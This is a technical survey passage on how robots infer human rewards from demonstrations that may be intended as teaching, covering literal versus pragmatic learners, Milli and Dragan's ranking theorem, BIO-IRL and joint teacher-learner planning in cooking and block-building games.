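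*Communication in Action* adds an experiment in which teaching could now lower a player's score. Players lost 1 point for every step and 10 for stepping on a red tile, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Green tiles could move a player two squares instead of one, with a 75% chance if they were "strong" and 25% if they were "weak". All 80 participants knew which kind they had. The 41 in the Show group also had to communicate this to a partner, and would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

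A teacher can jump repeatedly and let the partner count how often it works, or she can take a risk. Suppose a red tile lies between a green tile and a safe one. Jumping over the red tile loses 2.5 points on average if the green tiles are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. If walking around it takes five extra steps, a sensible player jumps only when the green tiles are strong.

An observer that understands this can learn from the attempt even when it fails. Suppose the observer expects players with strong tiles to try the jump 80% of the time and players with weak tiles 10% of the time (made-up figures). If it starts out thinking strong and weak tiles are equally likely, and then sees a player try the jump and land on red, its belief that the player has strong tiles rises to 73%. An observer that considered only the jump's outcome would lower that belief to 25%.

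Ho and colleagues simulated teachers for both kinds of observer. Both teachers jumped more than someone who was only playing the game, but only the teacher whose observer reasoned about intentions took more risks. People in the Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those in the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were 2.7 times as high. This is the best evidence in these papers that people plan for an observer who thinks about what they are trying to do. A rule such as "use the green tiles a lot" would explain the extra jumps but not the extra risks.

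The teachers accepted losses here, but the stakes made that an easy decision. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so a lesson that made the right answer just ten percentage points more likely made up for the 10 points lost on a red tile. Even people who wanted only to maximise their own bonus would have taught under those conditions.

The model comparison was less clear than for the coloured tiles. The teaching model fit better than the task-only model by about 32 per person in the Show group, but also by an average of 4.5 in the Do group, whose members had not been asked to teach. The Do group's improvement was statistically significant, so a significant improvement is not enough to identify a teacher. The difference between the groups is safer evidence.

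A further 320 people each watched one player's 16 rounds and judged whether the tiles were strong or weak. Their odds of being right more than doubled if the player had been teaching. Telling observers that the player was teaching made no difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues point out that these observers had only two possibilities to consider instead of eight, and that the demonstrations may have been clear enough that interpretation could add little. Another possible reason is that observers could work out for themselves that they were being taught. When Ho and colleagues simulated an observer who was unsure about this, it assigned a higher probability of teaching to players from the Show group, both in this experiment and in the one with coloured tiles.

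Studies of children suggest that a learner's expectations can matter more than this. Ho and colleagues reanalyse several, including one by Butler and Markman (2012) in which four-year-olds saw a wooden block pick up paperclips while an experimenter cleared a table. The experimenter either dropped the block on the paperclips, apparently by accident, placed it there deliberately without speaking, or told the child to watch before placing it there. The children then got blocks of their own. Those told to watch explored the blocks longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips, while the silent deliberate action had no more effect than the accident.

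Ho and colleagues explain the difference with their two learners. A literal learner treats putting the block on the paperclips as a slip made while tidying. A pragmatic learner infers that the adult wanted the child to see that such blocks are magnetic, and so draws a stronger conclusion from the same event. The children's own blocks were not magnetic, so those who had taken the event as a lesson spent the most time trying to make them work. Ho and colleagues built this explanation after the results were known, and three-year-olds did not show the pattern.

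## Misread demonstrations: when the learner is wrong about being taught

A robot that watches someone walk past a lawn usually can't tell whether she is trying to show it something. A literal learner assumes she is only doing the task, while a pragmatic learner assumes she chose her route to teach, and either may be wrong. Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse to mistake a person who is teaching for one who is only doing the task, or the reverse.

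Both mistakes can occur in the grass example, where the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and the person takes the pavement. As before, a literal learner's belief that grass is forbidden rises only to 2/3, which is too low if the person was teaching. A pragmatic learner reasons that a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If she was only walking, that conclusion is too strong, and it is false when grass is in fact allowed.

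### Four pairings on the lawn

Two kinds of walker and two kinds of learner make four pairings. One way to compare them is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the truth after the walk. It is 0 for a learner that is certain of the truth, −0.69 for one at even odds, and minus infinity for one that has ruled the truth out. The table averages over both possible rules about the grass and over the literal walker's random choice of route. (These figures are arithmetic on the example and do not come from the paper.)

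| Walker | Learner | Log score | Average belief in the truth | Names the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Teaching | Literal | −0.20 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Literal | Literal | −0.48 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | −∞ | 0.75 | 75% |

With a teaching walker, the literal learner loses points only when grass is forbidden, because its belief then stops at 2/3, which scores −0.41. With a literal walker, the literal learner also loses points when grass is allowed and she happens to take the pavement. The pragmatic learner rules out the truth on exactly those walks, which are a quarter of the total, and a single one makes its average score minus infinity.

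The infinite score comes from a learner that expects teachers never to make mistakes. If it instead expects a teacher to take the pavement by mistake 1% of the time when grass is allowed, its score with a literal walker is −1.16, still the lowest of the four.

### Why the order is no accident

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game in which both agents receive the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. It can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The literal human is H₀, and the other policies follow from hers:

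- The literal learner R₀ is the best response to H₀, so no other robot policy earns more with her.
- The teaching human H₁ makes an *improving response* to R₀. She does at least as well with that learner as H₀ does, but she need not do as well as possible.
- The pragmatic learner R₁ is the best response to H₁.

The theorem is

$$U(H_0,R_1)\;\le\;U(H_0,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_1),$$

and each inequality takes one line to prove. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so it does at least as well with her as R₁ does. H₁ improves on H₀ against R₀. And R₁ is the best response to H₁, so it does at least as well with her as R₀ does.

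Of the two mismatched pairs, a literal learner paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic learner paired with a literal human. The proof also works for any two neighbouring levels. The next level up has a human who teaches a pragmatic learner and a robot that expects her to.

The theorem requires only an improving response, so it applies to people who teach imperfectly, but a teacher can fail to meet even this requirement when the teaching weight is badly chosen. In the paperclip game, a teacher who earns a bonus for reducing the squared error of the robot's estimate makes one of each item too often if the weight η is large. Once η exceeds about 27, she and the literal learner earn less on average than an expert and the literal learner would, so her response is no longer an improving one and the middle inequality is false.

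It also matters whether the learner gives its best response. Suppose the payoff on the lawn is the probability the robot assigns to the truth, as in the fourth column of the table. A literal walker then does better with the pragmatic learner (0.75) than with the literal one (0.67), which contradicts the first inequality, because reporting an honest belief is not the best response under this score. After a walk on the pavement, a literal learner that reports its belief of 2/3 in "forbidden" can expect (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, but it could expect 2/3 if it claimed to be certain. The pragmatic learner scores higher because it is overconfident.

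Under the log score, by contrast, a learner maximises its expected payoff by reporting exactly what it believes, so the theorem applies. It also applies when the payoff is 1 for naming the right rule and 0 otherwise, if the learner names the rule it considers most likely. With this payoff, the two learners give the same answers on the lawn, and the ranking holds with ties.

### What a designer can conclude

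The theorem compares results for two kinds of human, one who teaches and a literal one who doesn't. A designer can choose the learner but rarely the human. The pragmatic learner has a higher payoff than the literal learner when the human teaches, and a lower one when the human is literal. Both of the literal learner's payoffs lie between the pragmatic learner's best and worst, so the literal learner is the better choice for a designer who wants to protect against the worst case.

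Which learner does better on average depends on how many people teach and how large the gains and losses are. On the lawn, a pragmatic learner that allows for 1% slips gains 0.20 over a literal learner with each teacher and loses 0.68 with each literal walker, so it does better on average only if more than about 78% of people teach.

A learner that knew the proportion of teachers could do better than either. If half of the people teach, a walker takes the pavement a quarter of the time when grass is allowed, so after seeing such a walk the learner should give "allowed" a probability of 0.20. Its average log score is −0.31, compared with −0.34 for the literal learner. In theory, then, the remedy is a more accurate model of people, but Milli and Dragan's experiments show why this may not work in practice.

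### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the paths that Ho and colleagues had recorded on the coloured tiles. Two simulated learners began by treating all eight reward functions as equally likely, then watched the paths and named the most likely reward function. The literal learner expected Boltzmann-noisy task behaviour, while the pragmatic learner expected a teacher who earns the belief bonus, modelled with Ho and colleagues' parameters.

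The pairings came out in this order, from the most accurate to the least:

| Accuracy | Person | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Asked to teach | Literal |
| Second | Asked to teach | Pragmatic |
| Third | Only doing the task | Literal |
| Lowest | Only doing the task | Pragmatic |

The highest and lowest accuracies differed significantly, which supports the theorem's main comparison. But the top two pairings were in the wrong order, with the literal learner doing slightly better than the pragmatic one even when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so the data don't establish that the literal learner is better with teachers, but the pragmatic learner did not show the advantage it was designed to have.

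When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did beat the literal one, as the theorem implies. The learner's calculations were therefore not at fault, so real teachers must differ from the model in some way that hurts the pragmatic learner more than the literal one.

### Are teachers only teaching some of the time?

One explanation the ranking suggests is that people who are asked to teach may do so only some of the time. The literal learner's payoffs with a teacher and with a literal human both lie between the pragmatic learner's two payoffs, so a mixture of the two kinds of person should affect the literal learner less than the pragmatic learner.

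Milli and Dragan first tested which model better described each person. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a population in which demonstrations followed the teaching model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

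They then modelled each person as mixing the two kinds of behaviour, acting at every step as a teacher with some fixed probability and as a literal human otherwise. A teaching probability of 0.5 best fitted the whole teaching group, but 0.01 and 0.99 also fitted far better than 0 or 1. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a single step with almost no probability under a model ruins the fit for the entire path. Mixing in even 1% of another model limits this effect. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tolerating unusual steps, whether or not people really switch between teaching and doing the task.

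Individuals also differed considerably, and the best estimates tended to cluster in two groups. This variation mattered more than the average. When every simulated person mixed teaching and doing equally, the pragmatic learner was still 97% accurate, but when each had the probability estimated for a real participant, its accuracy was 90%. Someone who teaches on half of her steps will probably still do something informative along the way, but the learner can misread the whole path of someone who never teaches.

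The hypothesis has support, but it only partly explains the result. At 90%, the pragmatic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal one, but with the real teachers it was not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in other ways, and that the best reason to choose a literal learner is its robustness to departures nobody has identified.

The lawn example shows how such a departure could do harm. With a weight of 1 and a small penalty for each pass, the model predicted that a teacher would pace twice beside a forbidden lawn before leaving, and would walk straight onto an allowed one. Suppose a real teacher paces once and leaves, which is a reasonable lesson. A literal learner counts one choice of pavement over grass and moves to a belief of 2/3 in "forbidden". A pragmatic learner doesn't expect a single pass under either rule, so its conclusion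 depends on which of two mistakes its model treats as more likely, and predictions about mistakes are the least reliable part of the model.

### When a better prediction makes a worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic learner the step-by-step mixture, but its accuracy with the real teachers did not improve. The change is a natural fix if a mixture describes people better. They present it as having the robot estimate how much a person teaches, instead of assuming that everyone does.

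They trace this to the difference between a model's *predictive likelihood* and its *inferential likelihood*. Predictive likelihood is the probability the model assigns to people's actions, given their reward functions. Inferential likelihood is the probability that a learner using the model assigns to people's true reward functions, given only their actions. The robot needs good inference, but researchers usually fit models of people for good prediction.

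Milli and Dragan prove with nine data points that the two can conflict. To put their abstract example on the lawn, suppose that there are three routes, across the grass, along a path or by the road. We watch three walks when grass is allowed and six when it is forbidden:

| Route | Walks, allowed | Walks, forbidden | Model A, forbidden | Model B, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
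| Path | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Road | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under both models, people take the grass with probability 2/3 and the path with probability 1/3 when grass is allowed. Model A also gives the correct frequencies when grass is forbidden, and the nine walks are four times as probable under model A as under model B.

For inference, only the three walks along the path matter, since the grass and the road each identify the rule with certainty under both models. A learner that starts from even odds and uses model A stays at 1/2 after each of them, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 0.125. With model B it moves to 2/3 in "forbidden", which is right twice and wrong once, for (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148. Model B predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but the data contain two such walks, not three.)

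Model B wins here because its exaggeration happens to offset an error in the learner's starting belief. The learner starts from even odds, although grass was forbidden on two-thirds of the walks. If it started from 1/3 and 2/3 instead, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. A more accurate model can lose on average to a less accurate one, unless it is perfectly accurate and the learner starts from the right belief.

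The tile data had no obvious imbalance of this kind, with eight demonstrations per person for eight reward functions, so the problem was probably in the models of behaviour. Many steps in a long path give no information about which colours are safe. If a researcher changes a model so that it predicts those steps better but predicts the few steps that distinguish the reward functions slightly worse, the robot will infer the reward function less accurately even though the model fits people's behaviour better overall.

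Fitting a model directly for inferential likelihood would avoid the problem, but it is much harder because every evaluation requires a sum over all possible reward functions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask more generally how accurate a model of people has to be. They point out that no model of people will ever be perfect, so if small errors in the model could cause catastrophic errors in the inferred reward, learning rewards from people would look doomed.

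### Setting how much to read into a demonstration

A learner need not choose between ignoring the possibility of teaching and relying on it completely. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum propose a method with an adjustable setting, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations D are both nearly optimal and informative:

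$$P(D\mid\theta)\;\propto\;e^{-\lambda\,\text{gap}(D,\theta)}\prod_{(s,a)\in D}P(a\mid s,\theta).$$

The product is the ordinary likelihood of Bayesian IRL. To find the gap for a candidate θ, the learner works out which demonstrations a very good teacher of θ would have given and measures how much the actual ones differ from these in informativeness. The confidence parameter λ sets how heavily the gap counts, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

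Suppose a walk on the pavement has a gap of 1 if grass is allowed, because a good teacher would have used the grass, and a gap of 0 if it is forbidden. After such a walk, the learner's belief in "allowed" is 33% at λ = 0, 16% at λ = 1 and about 0.002% at λ = 10. The right λ depends on the proportion of people who teach. If half do, the belief should be 20%, which requires a λ of about 0.69. As the proportion approaches 100%, the right λ grows without limit.

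Brown and Niekum illustrate BIO-IRL with a row of states that have orange, white and black features. A single demonstration is compatible with several policies, and ordinary Bayesian IRL treats them all as equally likely. BIO-IRL favours the one on which orange and black are equally good and both better than white, because if black had been better than everything else, an informative teacher would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right, which she did not do.

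They then compared the two methods on a simulated task of moving balls into four bins, using 50 randomly generated reward functions. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations. But an algorithm chose those demonstrations to be as informative as possible, and BIO-IRL uses the same algorithm to compute the gap, so the teacher matched the learner's assumptions by design. The experiment shows how much a learner can gain when it is right about its teacher. It doesn't test a high λ with a teacher who judges informativeness differently, or with someone who isn't teaching.

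### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, did test a learner of this kind with human teachers. Their learner adjusts a list of numbers w, such as reward weights, a little at a time. In each round it sees a small batch of possible examples, and the teacher picks the one that she expects to move w closest to the truth. She judges this from the learner's current predictions, which it reports to her. An ordinary learner takes a step of size ρ to reduce its error on the chosen example. The teacher-aware learner adds another term:

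$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\rho\,g_{\text{chosen}}-2\beta\rho^2\,\big(g_{\text{chosen}}-\bar g\big).$$

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on an example grows fastest. Its average over the batch is ḡ, weighted by how likely the learner thinks the teacher was to pick each example. The rationality parameter β describes how strongly the learner expects the teacher to favour the most helpful example. The added term, which is zero when β = 0, pushes w further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the others.

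Yuan and colleagues prove that the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as the ordinary learner if certain conditions hold. The main conditions are that β is large enough, that the learner also estimates the chosen example to be the most helpful, and that learning from it actually brings the learner closer to the truth than learning from the runner-up would. The guarantee therefore requires the learner to be right about why the teacher chose the example.

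With simulated teachers, the aware learner learned regression, image classification and IRL much faster, even when it could compare the chosen example with only one the teacher had passed over. Some of that speed may come from taking larger steps. Yuan and colleagues report a step size of 0.001 and a β of around 10,000, which make the coefficient of the added term about twenty times that of the ordinary one.

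In the human study, people taught reward maps of 25 squares, each good, bad or neutral. In each round they saw the learner's current map and ten arrows, each showing a direction to take from some square, and chose the arrow they thought would help most. Every participant taught both learners. The aware learner ended up significantly closer to the true rewards on every map, with p-values near zero. It learned less from people than from the simulated teacher, which behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed. When arrows were chosen at random, awareness brought no benefit, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to over-interpretation. The random condition pairs a pragmatic learner with someone who isn't teaching, which was also the worst pairing in the lawn example. The result also suggests that larger steps alone don't account for the aware learner's gains.

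One likely reason that expecting a teacher helped here, but not with the coloured tiles, is that the teacher chose from ten arrows that the learner could also see. The learner knew all her options and had to guess only how she chose among them. On the tiles, people invented whole paths, so the learner needed a model of every path they might have taken. The people with the arrows could also see what the learner had understood so far and correct it, while Milli and Dragan's learners watched recordings.

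A literal learner can be at a disadvantage when the teaching is in language. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) trained artificial listeners on descriptions from literal and pragmatic speakers, in a simple setting with a small vocabulary. Explicit, literal language helped every kind of learner, but learners given pragmatic language needed to reason about the speaker and the context. Pragmatic speakers save effort by leaving out what a listener can work out, so a literal learner gets less information from them. The teachers on the tiles instead took extra steps, which even a literal learner can use. In the theorem, the teaching human adapts to a literal learner, but a person who expects a pragmatic learner may leave out too much for a literal one to follow.

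### A teacher who plans further ahead than the learner assumes

A learner can be right that someone is teaching it and still be wrong about how. Sheller and Shafto (2024), in *The Alignment Problem in Curriculum Learning*, study a learner that expects the teacher to choose each example for its effect in the current round. The teacher actually plans several rounds ahead, but the learner still updates its belief as if she did not.

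This mismatch does little harm if the teacher's objective is the learner's belief in the true hypothesis. In simulations with randomly generated problems, planning up to four rounds ahead made only a marginal difference. Sheller and Shafto also prove that planning infinitely far ahead leads to the same choices as not planning at all. The learner will eventually reach the truth whatever example the teacher gives now, so she has no long-run reason to prefer one example over another.

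Sheller and Shafto also studied a teacher who wanted to keep the learner away from a particular wrong hypothesis. Her reward was ten times the distance between the learner's belief and the bad hypothesis, minus the distance between that belief and the true hypothesis. When she planned one or two rounds ahead, she could lower the learner's belief in the truth by steering the learner away from the bad hypothesis and towards a harmless but false one.

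A calculation with invented beliefs shows how. Suppose the learner gives 40% to the truth, 40% to the bad hypothesis and 20% to a neutral one. One example would change these to 50%, 40% and 10%, and another to 30%, 20% and 50%. Under the formula, the teacher will give up as much as ten percentage points of belief in the truth to remove one point from the bad hypothesis, so she picks the second example. The danger is greatest when the bad hypothesis resembles the true one, because evidence against either then tends to count against both.

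According to Sheller and Shafto, this cannot happen if the learner's belief in the truth rises in every round, on average over the examples the teacher might choose. Whether it rises depends on both the teacher's objective and the learner's assumptions. The penalty that misled this learner is another badly weighted teaching bonus, and planning made the teacher better at maximizing that bonus.

### Robots that are easier to teach

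Researchers began to infer rewards from behaviour because people find it difficult to write down the right objective for a robot. Milli and Dragan warn that if this inference works only with an accurate model of how people teach, designers have to specify that model instead, which may be at least as hard.

They suggest that a designer might gain more by helping people teach than by making the robot's interpretation more elaborate, since the two best results on the tiles both came from people who were trying to teach, whichever learner watched them. A simple robot may be better for this, because a person can more easily predict what it will conclude from her behaviour. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot, however accurately it models people, responds more readily to a person's cues and so gives her more control over what it does.

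## Meals and building blocks: solving for teacher and learner together

Lazarski and Fisac's work belongs to a line of research that uses no teaching bonus, so nobody has to choose a weight for one. It solves for the teacher's and learner's policies together, so that each is a good response to the other. The hard part is computing such a pair.

### Each policy depends on the other

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, start from a circular problem. How useful an action is to the teacher depends on what the robot will conclude from it. The robot's conclusion depends on which action she would have chosen under each θ, and her choice depends on how useful the actions are. They take their solution from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's research on human teaching, which looked for a way of choosing actions and a way of interpreting them that are consistent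 with each other.

The teacher in their model is Boltzmann-noisy and sees the robot's move before making her own. Write Q for the reward that the two can expect from now on if θ is true and the robot's belief is b. She chooses according to

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big),$$

and the robot, which knows this, updates its belief by

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\;b(\theta).$$

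The value of her action is then

$$Q=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q'(s',b')\big],$$

where r is the reward for the current step and Q′ is the value one step later, when the robot takes the action that is best on average for its new belief and she replies. Her reason to teach lies in Q′. A better-informed robot earns more from the next step on, so an informative action has a higher Q.

The new belief b′ in the last equation depends on Q, which the equation itself defines. Fisac and colleagues handle this by working backwards from the end of the task, so Q′ is already known at every step. They then look for a Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

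There may be more than one solution, as with the reversed code in the paperclip game. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object, or for a red one if the robot interprets it that way. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the pairing that stands out, but their equations do not include that preference.

### Fixing the robot's plan first

Malik and colleagues avoid the circularity by describing the robot's future behaviour as a *conditional plan*, which specifies what the robot does now and which plan it follows next after each action the teacher might take. The plan refers to her actions, not to a belief. Once the plan is fixed, a teacher who knows θ can work out where each of her actions leads, and what she would have done with a different θ no longer affects the outcome.

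Let σ be a plan that begins with the robot's action aᴿ and continues with the plan v(aᴴ) after the teacher's action aᴴ. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the reward that σ will earn from state s if θ is true. The value of an action to the teacher is

$$Q_H(s,a^H;\theta,\sigma)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\;\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta),$$

and the modified Bellman update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\,\max_{a^H}Q_H(s,a^H;\theta,\sigma).$$

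The algorithm begins with plans for the last step, uses their values to evaluate plans that start one step earlier, and continues back to the first step. It uses the robot's belief only at the first step, to average each plan's values over θ and pick the best plan.

In the cooking game that Malik and colleagues use, a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each turn, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of something or wait. The right meal earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose the game lasts two turns and the robot plans to prepare meat and then bread, whatever the person does. (This short version is worked out for illustration.) Her first move then leads to these rewards, if she plays the second turn as well as possible:

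| Her first move | If she wants soup | If she wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |

The update takes the highest entry in each column, which is 1 in both, so the plan always produces the right meal. It needs only the table's eight entries, whereas the imaginary coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction would consider 16 rules, one for every way of pairing a move for soup with a move for a sandwich. With five actions and ten reward parameters, the teacher's side takes 50 entries instead of almost ten million rules. The saving is exponential because the algorithm finds the teacher's best action separately for each θ. This loses nothing, because a rational teacher would have chosen that action anyway.

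Another plan does equally well. The robot again begins with meat, but then prepares tomatoes if the person started with bread, and bread otherwise. A person who wants a sandwich must now wait on her first turn, because starting with bread, which was fine under the other plan, would make the robot prepare tomatoes and ruin the meal. Both plans have a value of 1 for either meal, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one, but a person who doesn't know which plan the robot is following could easily ruin her meal.

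### Cooking with someone who makes mistakes

To allow for human error, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum in the update with an average over what the person might do:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{a^H}\pi^H(a^H\mid Q_H)\,Q_H(s,a^H;\theta,\sigma).$$

Any model of her choices works as long as the probabilities of her actions depend on her Q-values. Because those values account for how the robot will act later, she still teaches, but less reliably.

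Fisac and colleagues had already solved a small kitchen game with a Boltzmann-noisy person, using a modified version of a standard POMDP method. The robot initially considered the game's four recipes equally likely. The researchers compared the joint solution with standard IRL, in which the person ignores what the robot might infer and the robot assumes she does. The table gives the probability of cooking the right meal.

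| Person | Standard IRL | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the person's choices in this game are very noisy because every action's value is between 0 and 1. The person is at most 2.7 times as likely to choose a move that is sure to succeed as one that is sure to fail. At β = 5, the ratio can reach 148.

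The comparison changes both the person's behaviour and the robot's interpretation, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Another example from Fisac and colleagues isolates the interpretation. A person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so she soon runs out of useful things to do and waits. A pragmatic learner takes her waiting as a sign that she wants soup, since someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added spinach. A literal learner assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it reasons that she might leave the spinach to the robot even if she wanted salad. She makes the same moves with both, but only the pragmatic learner finishes the soup.

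The modified update made it possible to solve larger games exactly. With two ingredients, the times in seconds were:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also built the update into approximate methods and solved a game with around ten billion states. With four ingredients and four recipes, their version of a tree-search method earned 0.63 on average, compared with 0.51 and 0.43 for two existing methods, though the reported error margins of 0.12 to 0.22 are wide.

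In games with three ingredients, the joint solution always produced the right meal, while the standard IRL pair failed up to half the time. When the person in the IRL pair wants soup, she starts with any of the three ingredients at random. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with meat or bread. After seeing bread, a robot that began with even odds puts only a 60% chance on a sandwich. In the joint solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait, so Malik and colleagues call the waiting pure signalling.

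They then paired simulated people with robots trained on a different model of the person. When the person taught, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, averaged over the models used to train the robot. When she ignored what the robot might infer, the figure was about 70% if she was otherwise rational and 40% if she was noisy. As with the coloured tiles, success seems to depend a good deal on whether the person teaches, and perhaps less on whether the robot expects it.

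In a pilot study, 12 people, ten of them from technical backgrounds, played a two-turn version of the game with two virtual robots. The robot trained on the joint solution did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but each person played the five-recipe game only once with each robot. Ten of the 12 people preferred the robot trained on the joint solution.

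The experimenter had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would only watch. These labels encouraged people to act as the pragmatic learner assumed they would, and may have influenced the ratings as well. However, many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

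### Two blocks left to place

Lazarski and Fisac look for games in which one move by the person completely reveals her goal, so that the robot doesn't have to plan over beliefs while it works.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. The first two form a column, and the robot can't tell from these moves which of two shapes the person wants. Each agent then has one block left, which can go on top of the column or at its side. An L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape, called the low shape here, needs both at the side. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

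| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the low shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Their robot reasons through four levels. It first imagines a lone human, who builds as if no robot were there. It then imagines a literal learner that interprets her actions on this assumption, and a teaching human who anticipates how the literal learner will react. The fourth level is a pragmatic learner that expects the human to teach in this way, and the robot uses only this level to choose its moves in the real game.

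Suppose the literal learner's belief in the low shape is b. A lone human who wants the low shape and makes no mistakes always puts her block at the side. If she wants the L, either position is equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal learner's belief in the low shape is therefore

$$\frac{b\cdot 1}{b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

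This is the highest belief that any move by the person can produce, which Lazarski and Fisac call the inference ceiling. Assuming she is more rational can't raise it, because the formula already assumes perfect choice. More generally, if k actions are equally good for her true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are equally good for the other goal, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

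At b = 0.2, a block at the side raises the belief only to 1/3. The robot expects 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67 from putting its block at the side and 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 from putting it on top, so it puts the block on top and completes an L. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants an L and puts its block at the side, which also completes an L. Someone who wants the low shape can't get it from this robot. The same happens whenever 2b/(1 + b) is below 1/2, which is when b is below 1/3.

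Lazarski and Fisac describe such a robot as incorrigible in the short term because she cannot correct it. This is true in a model where she has only two possible moves, but a real person could also put her block somewhere absurd. They leave out such moves because a person with either goal would be extremely unlikely to make one, and they remark that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. She might therefore be able to stop the robot, but she still wouldn't get the low shape.

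### How a noisy robot breaks the tie

A teaching human can't do any better with this literal learner if the learner never makes mistakes. At b = 0.2, both of her moves lead to an L. Each move is worth 0 if she wants the low shape and 2 if she wants the L, so she has no reason to use a different move for each goal.

Lazarski and Fisac break the tie by having her expect a slightly noisy literal learner, with its own rationality parameter. If that parameter is 1, the learner puts its block at the side 34% of the time after she has done so, and on top 12% of the time after she has put hers on top. Her moves then differ in value:

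| Her move | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If the teacher wants the L, she does better to put her block on top, because the learner is then certain of her goal and rarely makes a mistake. If she wants the low shape, she needs the learner to make a mistake, which is more likely when she puts her block at the side and the learner is less certain. The pragmatic learner expects her to take any advantage, however small, so it concludes with certainty that a block on top means the L and a block at the side means the low shape.

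At b = 0.2, how rational must a person who wants the L be to choose the top 99% of the time? The answer depends on the noise she expects from the robot. (The figures are arithmetic on Lazarski and Fisac's formulas.)

| Rationality parameter of the imagined robot | β she needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | about 1,800 |

A very noisy robot hardly reacts to her move, so the move makes little difference. Lazarski and Fisac show that her β must then grow faster than the inverse of the robot's parameter for her move to remain a clear signal. As the robot's noise falls, its slips become exponentially rare, and the β she needs grows exponentially. This second problem arises only when b is below 1/3, because above that level even a noiseless robot's response makes one move better for each goal.

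At a robot parameter of 10, the two moves differ in reward by about 0.0025 for someone who wants the L, which is too little for a person to notice. Lazarski and Fisac also describe the code as a focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out. Nobody building the low shape alone would put a block on top, so a block there suggests the L. People might use the code for this reason without calculating anything, but this would have to be tested with people.

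### When signalling costs nothing

In the block game, a person can signal either goal without giving up any reward. Lazarski and Fisac call this *zero-cost pedagogy*. A signal qualifies if, when the robot gives its best reply, the two still earn as much as they would if both had known the goal from the start.
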